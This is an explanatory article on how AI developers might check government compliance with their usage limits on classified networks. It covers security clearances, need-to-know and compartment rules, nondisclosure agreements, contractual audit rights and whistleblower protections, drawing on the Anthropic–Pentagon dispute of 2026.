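# Cleared developer staff and contractual audit rights inside classified AI programs

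## AI models on classified networks and what their developers want to check

Cleared developer staff and contractual audit rights are two ways a company that makes an AI model might find out how a government uses it on classified networks. The issue became public in early 2026, when Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, fell out with the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025). Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Department wanted to allow every lawful use. Most of the argument was about who gets to set such limits. But even if the two sides had agreed on the terms, Anthropic would still have needed a way to check whether the Department was keeping to them, because Claude would have been running on networks that the company cannot normally see into.

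### Classified networks

The US government classifies sensitive national security information by the harm its release could do. Releasing confidential information could damage national security, releasing secret information could cause serious damage, and releasing top secret information could cause "exceptionally grave" damage. To read a document, a person needs both a clearance at the right level and an official task that requires the document (the need-to-know rule). Some information is also held in compartments, which are open only to people the government has approved by name.

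Secret and top secret material are also kept on separate computer networks, neither of which has an ordinary route to the public internet. People often call these networks air-gapped, though strictly an air gap means no connection to any less protected system, and some classified networks have guarded gateways through which approved files can pass. The difference is small for a software company, because in either case nothing leaves without a procedure and an official responsible for it.

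The Department grades the commercial cloud services it uses by Impact Level. Level 6 (IL6) covers information up to secret. The Department also uses the term IL7, although its published scale has long stopped at 6. People generally take IL7 to mean networks above secret. In a letter to the defense secretary, US senator Warren (2026) quoted the Department's plan to put commercial AI models into IL6 and IL7 environments to "augment warfighter decision-making in complex operational environments".

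The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the Department's network infrastructure, must accredit a cloud company at IL6, and few companies have received that accreditation. This is one reason AI developers first reached classified users through intermediaries.

### From developer to user

Claude reached classified networks through a chain of three companies. In November 2024, Anthropic, the data-analysis company Palantir and Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced a partnership to offer Claude to US defense and intelligence agencies, in a press release that TechPowerUp reprinted as *Anthropic and Palantir Partner to Bring Claude AI Models to AWS* (2024). Anthropic trained the model, and AWS supplied the computing, including SageMaker, its service for running machine-learning models. Palantir built Claude into its AI Platform and hosted the result in an environment with IL6 accreditation.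 The intended uses included document review and help with time-sensitive decisions, according to Axios's *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024). By public accounts, Claude was the first large language model used inside classified systems, according to Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon*.

Mathews (2026), in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was ‘never a sense’ AI products*, reported that the Department had been using Claude mainly through Palantir. "It's our stack that runs the LLMs," Karp told her, meaning that Palantir's software ran the language models. As the prime contractor, Palantir holds the government contract and supplies Anthropic's model under it. Users work with Palantir's software and may have no contact with Anthropic, so if Anthropic has a question about how someone is using Claude, Palantir is the obvious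 company to ask.

Commercial models also reach the Department by other routes. In July 2025 the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced direct awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (*CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies to Address National Security*, 2025). Anthropic began working with the Department on a version of its technology made for defense. The same notice listed several platforms through which staff could already use commercial models, including the Maven Smart System and an Army workspace powered by the company Ask Sage. Maven, a Palantir product for military intelligence and operations, came to include Claude. One developer's models may therefore reach the Department by several paths, with a different company in the middle of each, and how much the developer can learn about their use will depend on the path.

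### Usage limits and the reasons for checking them

Usage limits are a developer's restrictions, set by policy or contract, on how its model may be used. They matter most where they forbid uses that the law allows. Warren pointed out that no law prohibits the Department from using lethal autonomous weapons in warfare, and that it regularly acquires commercial datasets containing personal data on Americans. A Department directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive is the Department's own policy, and Warren asked whether the Department planned to change it. A contract that allows every lawful use therefore permits some uses that Anthropic's limits would exclude.

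Military lawyers, inspectors general and congressional committees look mainly for illegal or wasteful conduct. They have much less reason to look for lawful conduct that breaches a vendor's terms, so the vendor will probably have to watch for that itself, if anyone does. Congress was struggling to see even the terms. In July 2026, Warren complained that the Department had given Congress no details of the latest AI contracts beyond the phrase "lawful operational use".

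The Department's objection to such limits was partly practical. A senior official told Axios, as Scientific American reported, that there was a large gray area around Anthropic's restrictions and that the Department could not workably negotiate individual cases with a supplier. Karp sided with the military, arguing that America's adversaries will build and use the same tools whatever American companies do. He also said that, to his knowledge, the Department had no plans to use AI for domestic mass surveillance. His assurance carries some weight because Palantir runs the software, but the company also profits from the deployment, so a developer might reasonably want further assurance.

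The raid on Venezuela shows how awkward it can be for a developer to ask how its model was used. On January 3, 2026, US special operations forces captured the country's president, Nicolás Maduro, and the Wall Street Journal later reported that they had used Claude in the operation through Palantir. According to Scientific American, an Anthropic executive asked Palantir whether Claude had been used, and the question raised alarm at the Pentagon. Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, alleged that Palantir had told the Department of the inquiry. Anthropic rejects this account. It told Fortune that it had not discussed Claude's use in specific operations with any industry partner, outside routine technical conversations. The public evidence does not settle who is right. In either version, Anthropic had no independent view of the operation, and the Department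 treated a supplier's interest in it as a serious matter.

### Where commercial monitoring stops

Developers can monitor ordinary customers much more easily than users on classified networks. Requests sent over the internet go to servers run by the developer or a cloud company working with it. The developer can scan the traffic with classifiers, smaller models that sort text into categories such as "possible weapons request". It can keep prompt logs, which record what users asked and what the model answered. It can also compare accounts to spot patterns that no single request would reveal, and it can suspend customers. Staff could read any of this material, though most of it goes unread.

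On a classified network, the customer's side holds a working copy of the model, made up of its weights (the numbers that training produced) and the software to run them. An analyst's question goes from a workstation to a server inside the network and the answer comes back the same way, so the developer's machines receive nothing. Prompt logs may well exist, but a log of questions about classified matters is itself classified, so the customer cannot simply send it to the developer's office.

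Some safeguards can move with a model onto a classified network. Training a model to decline certain requests changes its weights, so that safeguard goes wherever the weights go. A developer can also supply classifiers to install alongside the model, if the customer agrees to run them. OpenAI calls its own set of such safeguards a safety stack. These tools can block a request, but an alert inside the network informs the developer only if one of its employees is authorized to be there and sees it. Whether monitoring stops at the boundary therefore depends on staffing and contract terms as well as the network's physical isolation.

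Even a developer with full access would have a lot to review. In its May 2026 announcement, as Warren quoted it, the Department said that in five months more than 1.3 million employees had generated tens of millions of prompts and deployed hundreds of thousands of agents (models set up to carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision). Those figures cover AI use across the Department and do not give a total for classified networks. Reading prompts one by one is impractical at that scale, so any serious check needs a way to choose what to examine.

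### Three channels and four steps

If the developer cannot receive traffic from the classified network, it must either send its own people in or get the customer to agree to open its records. In practice, there are three channels.

Cleared personnel are company employees whom a government has found eligible for access to classified information up to a stated level. The company usually needs a facility clearance too, which is the government's finding that the firm itself may have such access. Forward-deployed engineers work with the customer, often on its premises, to fit the product to the customer's tasks. They also need clearances to work on a classified system, but their job is to make the software work, and they learn about its use only incidentally. Some of them work for the prime contractor and have no obligations to the developer. An audit right is a contract term that lets one party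 inspect the other's records or systems. Governments commonly hold such rights over their contractors, but the right relevant here would let the developer inspect the government's records or systems. A cleared person would still have to carry out the inspection.

Each of these channels works as a check only if someone sees how the model is being used, recognizes that the use is forbidden, and reports it to a person with authority in the company, and the company then acts. Suppose a developer forbids mass domestic surveillance, and a military unit has bought a large file of mobile phone location data. An officer asks the model to pick out every phone that was near certain addresses last month, and some of those phones belong to Americans.

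Someone from the developer can see this only by coming across the prompt, the log or the tool the unit has built around the model. An engineer fixing a fault in another office will not come across them, and neither will an auditor whose contract gives access only to usage totals.

Prohibited uses can be hard to recognize. A surveillance file may hold device numbers without names or nationalities, and the unit using it may have a foreign target in mind and regard the Americans as incidental. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Scientific American that "whole armies of lawyers" were trying to interpret the phrase "illegal surveillance of Americans", and an engineer observing the work is poorly placed to do better. Autonomous weapons have a clearer definition, since they select and engage targets without human supervision. But in the same article,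 Peter Asaro of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control worried about systems that produce long target lists for a person to approve, which fall outside the strict definition while automating much of what concerns him. Newer models can also split a task among several agents, so an observer who sees only one agent's share may see only routine clerical work. An observer who knows only part of the story may also wrongly accuse a customer.

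Even an engineer who is sure they saw a breach may be unable to report it to their manager, because what they saw is classified and the manager may lack a clearance or a need to know. The people who could act on the breach then don't learn of it, even though one of the company's employees knows.

Finally, the company needs a way to respond and the willingness to use it. It can object, withhold newer models, decline to renew or go to court. Anthropic's experience suggests that the consequences may be serious and that a developer's bargaining position can change quickly, though its dispute was over the terms themselves and not a proven breach. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quoted Michael as saying that the Pentagon's reliance on a single model had been a mistake, and that his first aim was to have several. Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s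 Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, reported that by October Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, was saying that users building applications could pick their own models and that the loss of Claude had had no operational impact. Sankar sells the software that makes switching easy, which is a reason to discount his claim somewhat. But if he is even roughly right, a single developer's threat to withdraw now gives it less leverage than it did in January.

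A channel that fails at any one of these four steps gives the developer no working check. It may still have some deterrent value, because people behave differently when they think someone might be watching. That effect will fade if users learn that the observer cannot pass anything on.

### Chronology, July 2025 to December 2026

The Department made its prototype awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on July 14, 2025, with a ceiling of $200 million each. Talks with Anthropic broke down the following winter. On February 27, 2026, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was labeling it a supply chain risk (Michigan Public, *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic*, 2026). OpenAI reached an agreement with the Department the next day. Google made its own deal in April, and on May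 1 the Department announced agreements for its classified networks with eight companies: SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle. On August 27 a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled that the designation was unlawful and blocked it, according to news reports quoted in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026). The label stayed in force because the Department had also applied it under a second law, and on September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld that designation with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). Meanwhile the Department was removing Claude, for which Trump had allowed six months. In March the Department's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the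 Anthropic products in use in operations in Iran (Bloomberg, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). On September 10 Michael said the move was about 90 percent complete, with the Palantir and Maven work finished months earlier and the rest due by the end of the month. Sankar said on October 11 that Claude had "already been replaced". The removal is probably complete, but as of early December the Department does not appear to have confirmed publicly that the last classified workload has moved, and the evidence for the last 10 percent is Michael's forecast and a contractor's remark on television.

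## Who may see what under clearances, need-to-know and compartments

Before a developer's employee can look at how a military unit uses a model, the US government has to make five decisions. It must clear the company, clear the employee, determine that the employee needs the particular information, approve the employee by name for any compartment that holds it, and admit the employee to the room and the computer system. Different officials make these decisions, and approval at one stage does not oblige the next official to approve. Knowing that an AI company has cleared staff is therefore not enough to know what those staff can see.

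### The rules in force

*Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009), the basic text, allows officials to classify information on subjects such as military operations, weapons systems and intelligence activities, provided they can describe the damage that disclosure would do. Anyone who restates or summarizes classified material must carry its markings over to the new document, so a model's summary of a secret report is also secret.

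The later parts of the order, published on govinfo (the government's publishing service), require anyone given access to classified information to have a clearance, a need-to-know and a signed nondisclosure agreement. The order still appears to be in force. In September 2026 the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* treated it as the governing text and urged Congress to write its own classification rules.

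Companies come under a separate regulation, the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), found in the Code of Federal Regulations at 32 CFR Part 117. It replaced an older Department of Defense manual in February 2021, and the government's online text was current to July 17, 2026. An August 2021 amendment gave the Department's contractors more time to begin reporting foreign travel, which doesn't affect who may see classified information.

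The government uses a form, DD 254 ("Contract Security Classification Specification"), to tell a company which secrets it will handle under a given contract. The form states the clearance level the contract requires, the special categories of information the work involves, and where the contractor will see or store classified material. A prime contractor issues a similar form to its subcontractors and ordinarily cannot offer them more access than its own form gives. If a developer wanted its reviewers to read prompt logs, an official would have to provide for it in this form and in the contract's description of the work. A developer that reached the Department through Palantir, as Anthropic did, would probably have to get Palantir to ask.

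The rules for compartments are harder to trace because the regulation leaves most of them to individual contracts and agency directives. They may also have changed for AI in ways the public cannot see. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a new policy on AI in national security systems within 90 days, along with a classified annex.

### Facility clearance

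For most military contractors, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) decides whether the company may access classified information. The conditions are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*. A company cannot apply for its own clearance. A government customer or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it, and the government must have a legitimate need for the company to have access. So a developer that wants to check on a customer depends on that customer, or on the prime contractor between them, for this first step.

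DCSA vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons were in place at the time, so the Department evidently did not think such limits made a supplier unfit to hold secrets. A facility clearance makes a company eligible for access, but officials still have to provide that access. According to the same order, Anthropic had no direct visibility into how the Department used its model.

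DCSA examines a company's ownership, its record of lawful conduct and its senior people. Foreign ownership can block a clearance or bring extra conditions, which matters for developers that raise money abroad. Three officials must hold personal clearances at the level of the company's own clearance: the senior manager responsible for the cleared operation, a security officer, and the head of a program to detect insider threats. The Code of Federal Regulations also requires the senior manager to remain fully informed of the facility's classified operations. These rules give a developer at least one cleared person with real authority, although the duty to remain informed presumably does not override the limits on individual compartments.

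Other directors and executives can stay uncleared if DCSA agrees and the company's board formally excludes them from classified information. The board must also affirm that the excluded person holds no position that could "adversely affect the organization's policies or practices in the performance of classified contracts". That would be hard to affirm of the executive who decides whether a customer has broken the company's usage policy and whether to withhold the next model, since those decisions arguably do affect the performance of classified contracts. A developer that plans to enforce its usage limits would do better to get that executive cleared, though the executive would still have to meet the need-to-know and compartment requirements like anyone else.

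DCSA decides separately whether a company may store classified material. Without that approval, a company with a Top Secret clearance can send staff to read documents at a government site but can't keep a copy of a log in its own office. The government can also end a company's clearance once the company no longer needs access. A developer that loses its classified contracts may therefore lose the clearance it needs to examine how the customer used its model under those contracts.

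### Personal clearance

An employee's clearance starts with the employer, which must find that the employee needs access to work on a classified contract. The government then investigates and decides whether the person is eligible. Secret and Top Secret clearances require different levels of investigation, and the Top Secret investigation is also used for people who will need access to compartmented intelligence. Only US citizens can hold a full clearance, but non-citizens can receive a limited authorization up to Secret. AI developers employ many researchers from abroad, so some of the people who understand a model best may never qualify to observe its use on a Top Secret network.

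Two lesser provisions in the Code of Federal Regulations make it harder to staff an inspection. Contractors may request clearances only for the minimum number of people the work requires and may not build up a "cache of cleared employees". A developer therefore can't clear twenty reviewers in case it someday wants to look into a complaint. Contractors also may not request clearances for a subcontractor's employees. Palantir could sponsor Anthropic as a company, but Anthropic would have to request clearances for its own people. It could also request one for an outside expert if it hired that person as a consultant.

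Current clearance times are hard to establish. Bureaucracy Times' *The Clearance Office's Numbers Are Mostly Wrong* (2026) reported that the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, had found 63 percent of the intelligence director's clearance statistics inaccurate or incomplete. An error in the timeliness figures ran from 2020 to 2024. The outlet is a commentary site, but if its account of the audit is right, the official averages for those years are unreliable for planning a deployment.

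In September 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had roughly 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance, according to *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Those are government recruits, and contractors' employees may wait more or less time. DCSA was more hopeful three months earlier. In *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026), an official there described trying to use AI for many small decisions that then go to a person. Even if that shortens the background check as much as the agency hopes, it won't shorten the wait for a sponsor, a compartment or a desk in a secure room. The 18 months Anthropic spent is the firmest figure available for an AI developer, and it covers only the company.

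A clearance lasts only as long as the government is satisfied with the holder. If the government suspends an employee's eligibility, the employer must cut off access immediately. An inspector from the developer would face that risk while looking for things the customer might not want to disclose.

### Need-to-know

Even if the company and its reviewer both hold Top Secret clearances, the reviewer still needs an official reason to see each piece of information. Most attempts to check usage limits would probably fail because of this requirement. The order's text on govinfo defines need-to-know as a finding within the executive branch that a person requires specific information to perform or assist in a "lawful and authorized governmental function". Under a separate definition for contractors in the Code of Federal Regulations, someone who already has authorized access decides whether the recipient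 needs the information for tasks "essential to the fulfillment of a classified contract or program".

The contractor definition is looser about who decides whether someone has a need-to-know. A cleared Palantir engineer could decide that a cleared Anthropic engineer needs to see a particular error message, without asking a general. But the purpose of access is strictly limited to what the contract requires.

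A developer might ask to read an intelligence unit's prompt logs to find out whether the unit has used the model to analyze Americans' movements in bulk. An official might well refuse, arguing that the developer is enforcing a private promise and that enforcing a supplier's policy is not the government's job. Because such limits can go beyond the law, the results would not show whether anyone had broken it. The 2026 White House memorandum partly supports this position. It makes commanders and agency heads accountable for the legality of AI use and for Americans' civil liberties, and gives suppliers no part in that task. It also directs agencies to ensure that no company can block, degrade or secretly alter a system on which the military depends. If the contract does not provide for review, the refusal looks sound.

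A contract can give the developer the need-to-know it would otherwise lack, since governments routinely hire companies to carry out governmental functions. A firm that tests a radar for the Air Force sees classified results because testing the radar is its job. The same memorandum requires agencies to test, evaluate and verify their AI systems, and it defines "controllability" as including the ability to monitor what a system does and correct it. If a contract told the developer to review a sample of prompts each month for malfunctions and for uses outside the agreed limits, the reviewer would be doing contracted work and helping the government with a task the president has assigned to it. Reading logs would not let the developer switch the model off, so the ban on outside interference need not prevent this review.

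This reply seems right about the definition, but it means that a great deal depends on how the contract is worded. If the contract requires the developer to measure accuracy, the developer needs to see wrong answers. It has much less need to see a correct answer to a forbidden question, and a model that efficiently sorts through Americans' phone records may be working exactly as the customer wants. The clause would have to include compliance with the usage limits in the review and identify the records the reviewer needs.

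The government also decides whether to buy the review, whether to treat it as essential, and whether a particular log falls within it. Neither the executive order nor the memorandum creates a right that a company can enforce in court. A developer might have a breach-of-contract claim against the government, but it could not win access to a document simply by persuading a judge that it had a need to know.

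### Compartments and special access programs

Compartments require a further approval from another official. Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) is intelligence that could reveal sources, methods or analytical processes. The director of national intelligence sets the rules and has authority over access, but individual agencies administer access in practice. A Top Secret clearance makes an employee a plausible candidate for SCI, but the responsible agency must approve access to each compartment before the employee can see the material in it.

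Special access programs protect other especially sensitive work, including weapons projects and military operations. Unless the president authorizes someone else, only six senior officials and their principal deputies may create them. The defense secretary can create them for military operations, while the director of national intelligence is responsible for those about intelligence sources and methods. Unless a statute requires the program, the official must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that ordinary rules would not protect it. The order also calls for keeping the number of people with access reasonably small. A supplier's request to add a reviewer therefore conflicts with the purpose of the program, even when everyone trusts the reviewer.

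The Information Security Oversight Office monitors the classification system across agencies. For the most sensitive programs, however, the order on govinfo allows an agency head to admit only the office's director and none of its staff. A developer could take this as a precedent for admitting a single, carefully chosen inspector, but it could hardly expect to send a team.

DCSA may also have no role, because the secretary or deputy secretary of defense can approve a "carve-out", which relieves the agency of security oversight for a special access program. The officials who cleared the company may then know nothing about some of its work. According to the Code of Federal Regulations, a company normally has to accept a program's security terms before the government will discuss participation. A developer that wants inspection rights in such a program would therefore be negotiating for them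 after it had agreed to the secrecy.

The government groups special access programs by how much it admits about them. In an acknowledged program, such as the B-21 bomber, it confirms the program's existence and broad purpose but keeps the details secret. The existence of an unacknowledged program is secret from anyone not approved for it. A waived program is an unacknowledged one for which the defense secretary has also set aside the normal reports to Congress. Under a statute on special access programs, the secretary must still inform the chair and senior minority member of each congressional defense committee, but need not inform the other members.

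A company can work on an unacknowledged program without most of its cleared staff finding out. The government approves a few employees, who work in a separate room or on a separate part of a network. The paperwork describing the program may itself be classified, and the people involved aren't allowed to confirm the work even to colleagues with the same clearance. Those colleagues may notice a locked door or an absence from meetings, but they can't get an explanation just by asking.

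With AI models, the work need not even take place on the developer's premises. A prime contractor that already has the model could install another copy for a hidden program and brief only its own engineers. The developer might bill more for licenses, or see no change if the contract charges a flat fee. It can't ask to inspect a program it doesn't know exists. An audit clause covering "all deployments" would help only if the customer had to disclose every deployment to somebody on the developer's side.

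### The room and the system

An approved employee still needs physical access to the information. Compartmented intelligence is normally kept in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a room or building that the government has accredited for it. An official responsible for the facility controls entry. *What are SCIFs and why is construction booming in Northern Virginia?* (Roeder, 2026) describes rooms with no windows, phones or ground-floor access, and with aluminum shielding and isolated power. Costs start at about $1.5 million. A large AI developer can afford that, but the government must still accredit the facility, and the customer's logs may be in a facility owned by someone else.

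The building boom and the Department's response both suggest that secure space is scarce. *Pentagon kicks off pursuit of mobile SCIFs to aid defense companies* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Department plans to produce about 50 mobile SCIFs to help defense companies. Fifty is a small number for thousands of cleared contractor sites, but the units could help a company that has cleared staff and no secure space for them to work in.

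Some suppliers are also moving the computing into secure buildings. Constantin (2026), in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*, reported that the cloud company CoreWeave and the contractor Leidos planned to run an AI cloud in accredited data centers. An inspector might be able to examine the model's operation there. Whether the inspector could also read what users typed would depend on the system's permissions, because being allowed into a data center doesn't give someone an account on every machine inside.

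The owner of a classified system decides who gets an account and what each account can open. In AI systems, these controls often apply to the documents a model consults. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes how this works with retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a document library and passes relevant passages to the model. An analyst working on Iraq gets a library of documents on Iraq. If she asks about secret agents in China, the system has nothing to retrieve, and the model cannot answer from its training because it was not trained on those files. This keeps curious users out of other compartments, and it would restrict a developer's engineer in the same way.

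It may also leave the engineer with less to inspect. German reported that secure systems often erase questions and answers from their memory at the end of a session. Some traces may remain, since the operator may keep a separate security log. But a developer can't assume that a prompt from last month still exists, and an inspector with every necessary approval could find that the customer never kept the records.

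### An engineer approved for two of five programs

In a hypothetical case, an engineer at an AI developer holds a Top Secret clearance, and her employer has a facility clearance at the same level. Five special access programs use the company's model, each with its own copy of the software and its own document library. Officials have approved her for programs A and B, where she fixes faults. Of the other three, C is acknowledged, D is unacknowledged, and E is waived.

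| What she might want to open | Can she? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| The original model weights at her company's office | Yes, if her employer allows it | They contain no government secrets |
| Logs of a fault she is fixing in program A | Yes | She has the approval, the task and a system account |
| Logs from another team in program A | Probably not | She has the approval, but her task gives her no need-to-know |
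| Program B's whole document library | Probably not | Her task may require only a few of the documents |
| A version of the model trained further on program C's files | No | The weights may now hold program C's secrets |
| Program C's prompt logs | No | She can ask for approval, since she may know that C exists |
| Anything from programs D and E | No | She may not know that there is anything to ask for |
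| Total usage across all five programs | Only with special permission | The total could reveal the hidden programs |

The usage total in the last row can be classified even though it contains no one's prompts, because the executive order lets officials classify a collection of harmless facts when together they reveal something secret. If the engineer knew how much computing A, B and C used, she could infer from a total for all five that somebody else was using the model. Officials could give her a total for A and B only, or a figure vague enough to conceal the rest. She couldn't work out from either what share of the model's use she had been able to examine.

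Suppose she reviews everything she may open in A and B and finds no forbidden use. She has covered parts of two of the five programs, though she may believe she has covered two thirds of the programs because she knows of only three. Two out of five is also a poor guide to the share of prompts she has seen, since a single hidden program could generate more traffic than the other four together. There is also little reason to treat A and B as typical, because officials chose them for her in order to get faults fixed.

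With the government's agreement, the developer could get a second engineer approved for C and have a third employee working in D. The three still could not compare what they had found, because none of them would be approved for all the programs under discussion. To review all five programs together, the company would need the government to approve a single reviewer for all of them, with a review task that gave that person a reason to read the logs in each.

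## What a cleared employee may tell their company

Suppose the engineer approved for programs A and B is fixing a fault in program B when she sees in a log that someone asked the model to sort a large file of phone locations. Many of the phones appear to be in Ohio. Her company's contract with the Department of Defense forbids mass domestic surveillance. She doesn't know why the unit has the file or what its lawyers have said, but she thinks her company should look into it.

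OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* lists "cleared OpenAI personnel" among the protections for the company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. How much protection these employees provide depends on whom they can tell about what they see.

### Standard Form 312

Before she saw anything classified, the engineer had to sign the U.S. Government's *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement* (Standard Form 312). It allows her to share classified information only if she has officially verified that the government has authorized the recipient to have it, or if the responsible agency has given her written permission in advance. The agreement covers spoken and unmarked information, so it applies even if she describes the log from memory. It still binds her after she leaves the job, unless an official releases her in writing.

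A cleared employee who is unsure whether a detail is classified must confirm with an authorized official that it is unclassified before she repeats it to anyone without authorization. The customer may therefore learn of her concern before her manager does.

She can lose her clearance over a breach, and probably the job that depends on it. The government can also seek a court order to stop a disclosure, or prosecute her. The most relevant criminal law listed on the form is probably section 793 of title 18, part of the Espionage Act. It covers willfully giving national defense information to anyone not entitled to receive it, including an uncleared chief executive, and the maximum sentence is ten years.

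Contractors do face such charges. *FBI arrests CIA contractor for allegedly leaking classified material* (Parks, 2026) reported an arrest that October for unlawfully transmitting national defense information. Prosecutors would probably be less interested in an engineer who told only her boss about a broken contract term. But the government can revoke her clearance without a criminal trial, so few employees would want to take the risk.

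The company must itself keep the information from most of its staff. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safeguarding classified information*, the need-to-know rule applies inside the company too, regardless of seniority. A policy team that investigates possible breaches doesn't meet that rule just because the company needs its work, since the work must be essential to the contract.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Classification* requires contractors to keep protecting leaked information, even after the press reports it, until the agency formally tells them otherwise. If a cleared Anthropic employee had known whether the military used Claude in the Venezuela raid, and the answer was classified, that employee could not have confirmed the newspaper reports to an uncleared colleague.

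### Cleared executives and lawyers

A cleared employee would naturally tell the company's senior manager for classified work. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedures* requires this manager to stay fully informed of the facility's classified operations, and a developer could argue that those include anything its engineers find in program B. The Department could reply that the rule covers how the company runs its own classified work, not how a military unit uses a model.

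For ordinary secret information, the company has some room to decide that the manager needs to know. For a special access program such as B, the program's officials decide, and they can refuse in order to keep the access list short, even if they don't dispute anything the engineer saw.

Even a cleared manager has signed the same agreement as the engineer and can't repeat the details to an uncleared chief executive. If only the chief executive can act on a breach, telling the manager achieves little. A developer would do better to authorize the cleared manager in advance to object to a use, open a contract dispute or hold back new work. Google's Classified Team, a group of cleared employees in Israel, also raises the question of what the rest of a company can learn from the few who have access.

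A cleared employee also can't freely share classified information with the company's lawyers. Attorney-client privilege can keep a conversation out of court, but it doesn't give the attorney a clearance. A cleared lawyer on the company's staff, like any other employee, needs a reason under the contract to receive the information. If the company hires an outside attorney solely for a court case, the agency with jurisdiction over the information must specifically authorize disclosure to that attorney. The company also can't give classified information to a court unless the agency or the government's attorney in the case instructs it to. If the developer and the government went to court over a breach, the government would therefore control much of what the developer's lawyers could read.

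An uncleared lawyer can explain the form and the reporting routes without hearing the facts. Andrew Bakaj did something similar for a government employee who had filed a complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence. According to Common Dreams, Bakaj told the Wall Street Journal that he had not been allowed to see the complaint.

### Approved summaries

The engineer could also try to get an unclassified summary to the chief executive. A paraphrase of classified information is still classified, so leaving out the names isn't enough. "A unit used our model to sort Americans' phone records" would probably stay classified, since it describes what program B does. "A question has arisen under the surveillance clause in one deployment" is more likely to be unclassified. The chief executive would learn from it that something needs attention, but not how many people were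 involved or whether the unit had a foreign target.

The contracting agency decides whether the sentence is classified. If the company disagrees, it can ask for a correction and then file a formal challenge. If the company has no written answer after 60 days, it asks the government's industrial security agency for help, and if it has no response after 120 days, it can appeal to an interagency panel. The regulation forbids the government from punishing a company for filing a challenge. Only someone who already has access can describe the disputed information, so the engineer might have to write the challenge herself.

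The executive order on classification forbids officials from classifying information to conceal violations of law or prevent embarrassment. This would help the company if the unit had broken the law and an official was hiding it. It helps less when the unit's use is lawful but breaks the contract, and the official may have a good reason to protect the unit's target or methods.

A company could make this easier by settling in advance the wording its employees may use. Contractor employees apply the agency's classification guidance when they write new documents. If the guidance listed the mere fact that a question had arisen under a usage clause as unclassified, the engineer could report that fact to her chief executive without waiting for a ruling. The regulation allows contractors to help draft such guidance if the security agency agrees. The contracting agency could still refuse to include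 the line, and probably would for an unacknowledged program.

### Acting on a warning without the facts

If the sentence gets through, the chief executive will know that there is a question about surveillance somewhere. The company can then ask for a classified meeting between its cleared manager and the Department, or object in writing through that manager. It can also decline to renew the contract or, where the contract permits, withhold the next model. The manager does not have to give the board classified reasons for any of these steps.

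The directors may still be reluctant to act, because they would be risking a large contract on the word of one colleague whose evidence they can't examine. They also couldn't tell whether the breach was a single mistaken query or an ongoing program. A board could agree beforehand to accept the cleared manager's recommendation in such cases, though some boards would reasonably hesitate to give one manager that much power.

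The company would also have trouble explaining itself to investors. Even unclassified information about a classified contract usually needs government review before publication, and the rule expressly covers reports to stockholders. Unless the agency specifically objects, the company may say without review that it received the contract and whether the work will require hiring or layoffs. It might still need permission to explain the reasons for any layoffs.

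If the company sued for breach of contract, the government could invoke the state secrets privilege, which keeps evidence out of court when disclosure would harm national security. The company might then be unable to prove the breach, even if both sides knew it had happened.

### Inspectors general, Congress and the whistleblower laws

The engineer can also report to the government. The whistleblower laws protect her as an employee, but the company has no equivalent right. The company may not take one agency's classified information to another federal agency without the first agency's authorization.

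The law that protects a cleared employee depends on which agency is the customer. 10 U.S.C. 4701 (*Title 10—Armed Forces*) covers employees of Defense Department contractors but excludes work for the intelligence community. 50 U.S.C. 3234 (*Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community*) covers contractors' employees at six named agencies, including the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), and at others the president designates. A contractor's engineer working for an Army intelligence unit might be covered by neither law, because the Army's intelligence arm belongs to the intelligence community but is not one of the six named agencies.

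Both laws cover a cleared employee's disclosures to certain people inside her company. Under section 4701, she may go to an employee responsible for investigating misconduct, such as a compliance officer. Under section 3234, she may go to supervisors responsible for the subject, up to the head of the contractor, which appears to include the chief executive. But section 3234 protects only lawful disclosures, and the Department's procurement rule under section 4701, *Whistleblower Protections for Contractor Employees*, creates no new right to disclose classified information. So she may take her complaint to an uncleared executive only if it contains no classified information.

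The Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Issues New Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement* reports that Standard Form 312, the agreement in its title, preserves existing whistleblower rights, and that some of the language doing so was new when the government revised the form. So a cleared employee can take classified evidence to an inspector general, who investigates misconduct within an agency, provided the inspector general has the necessary access.

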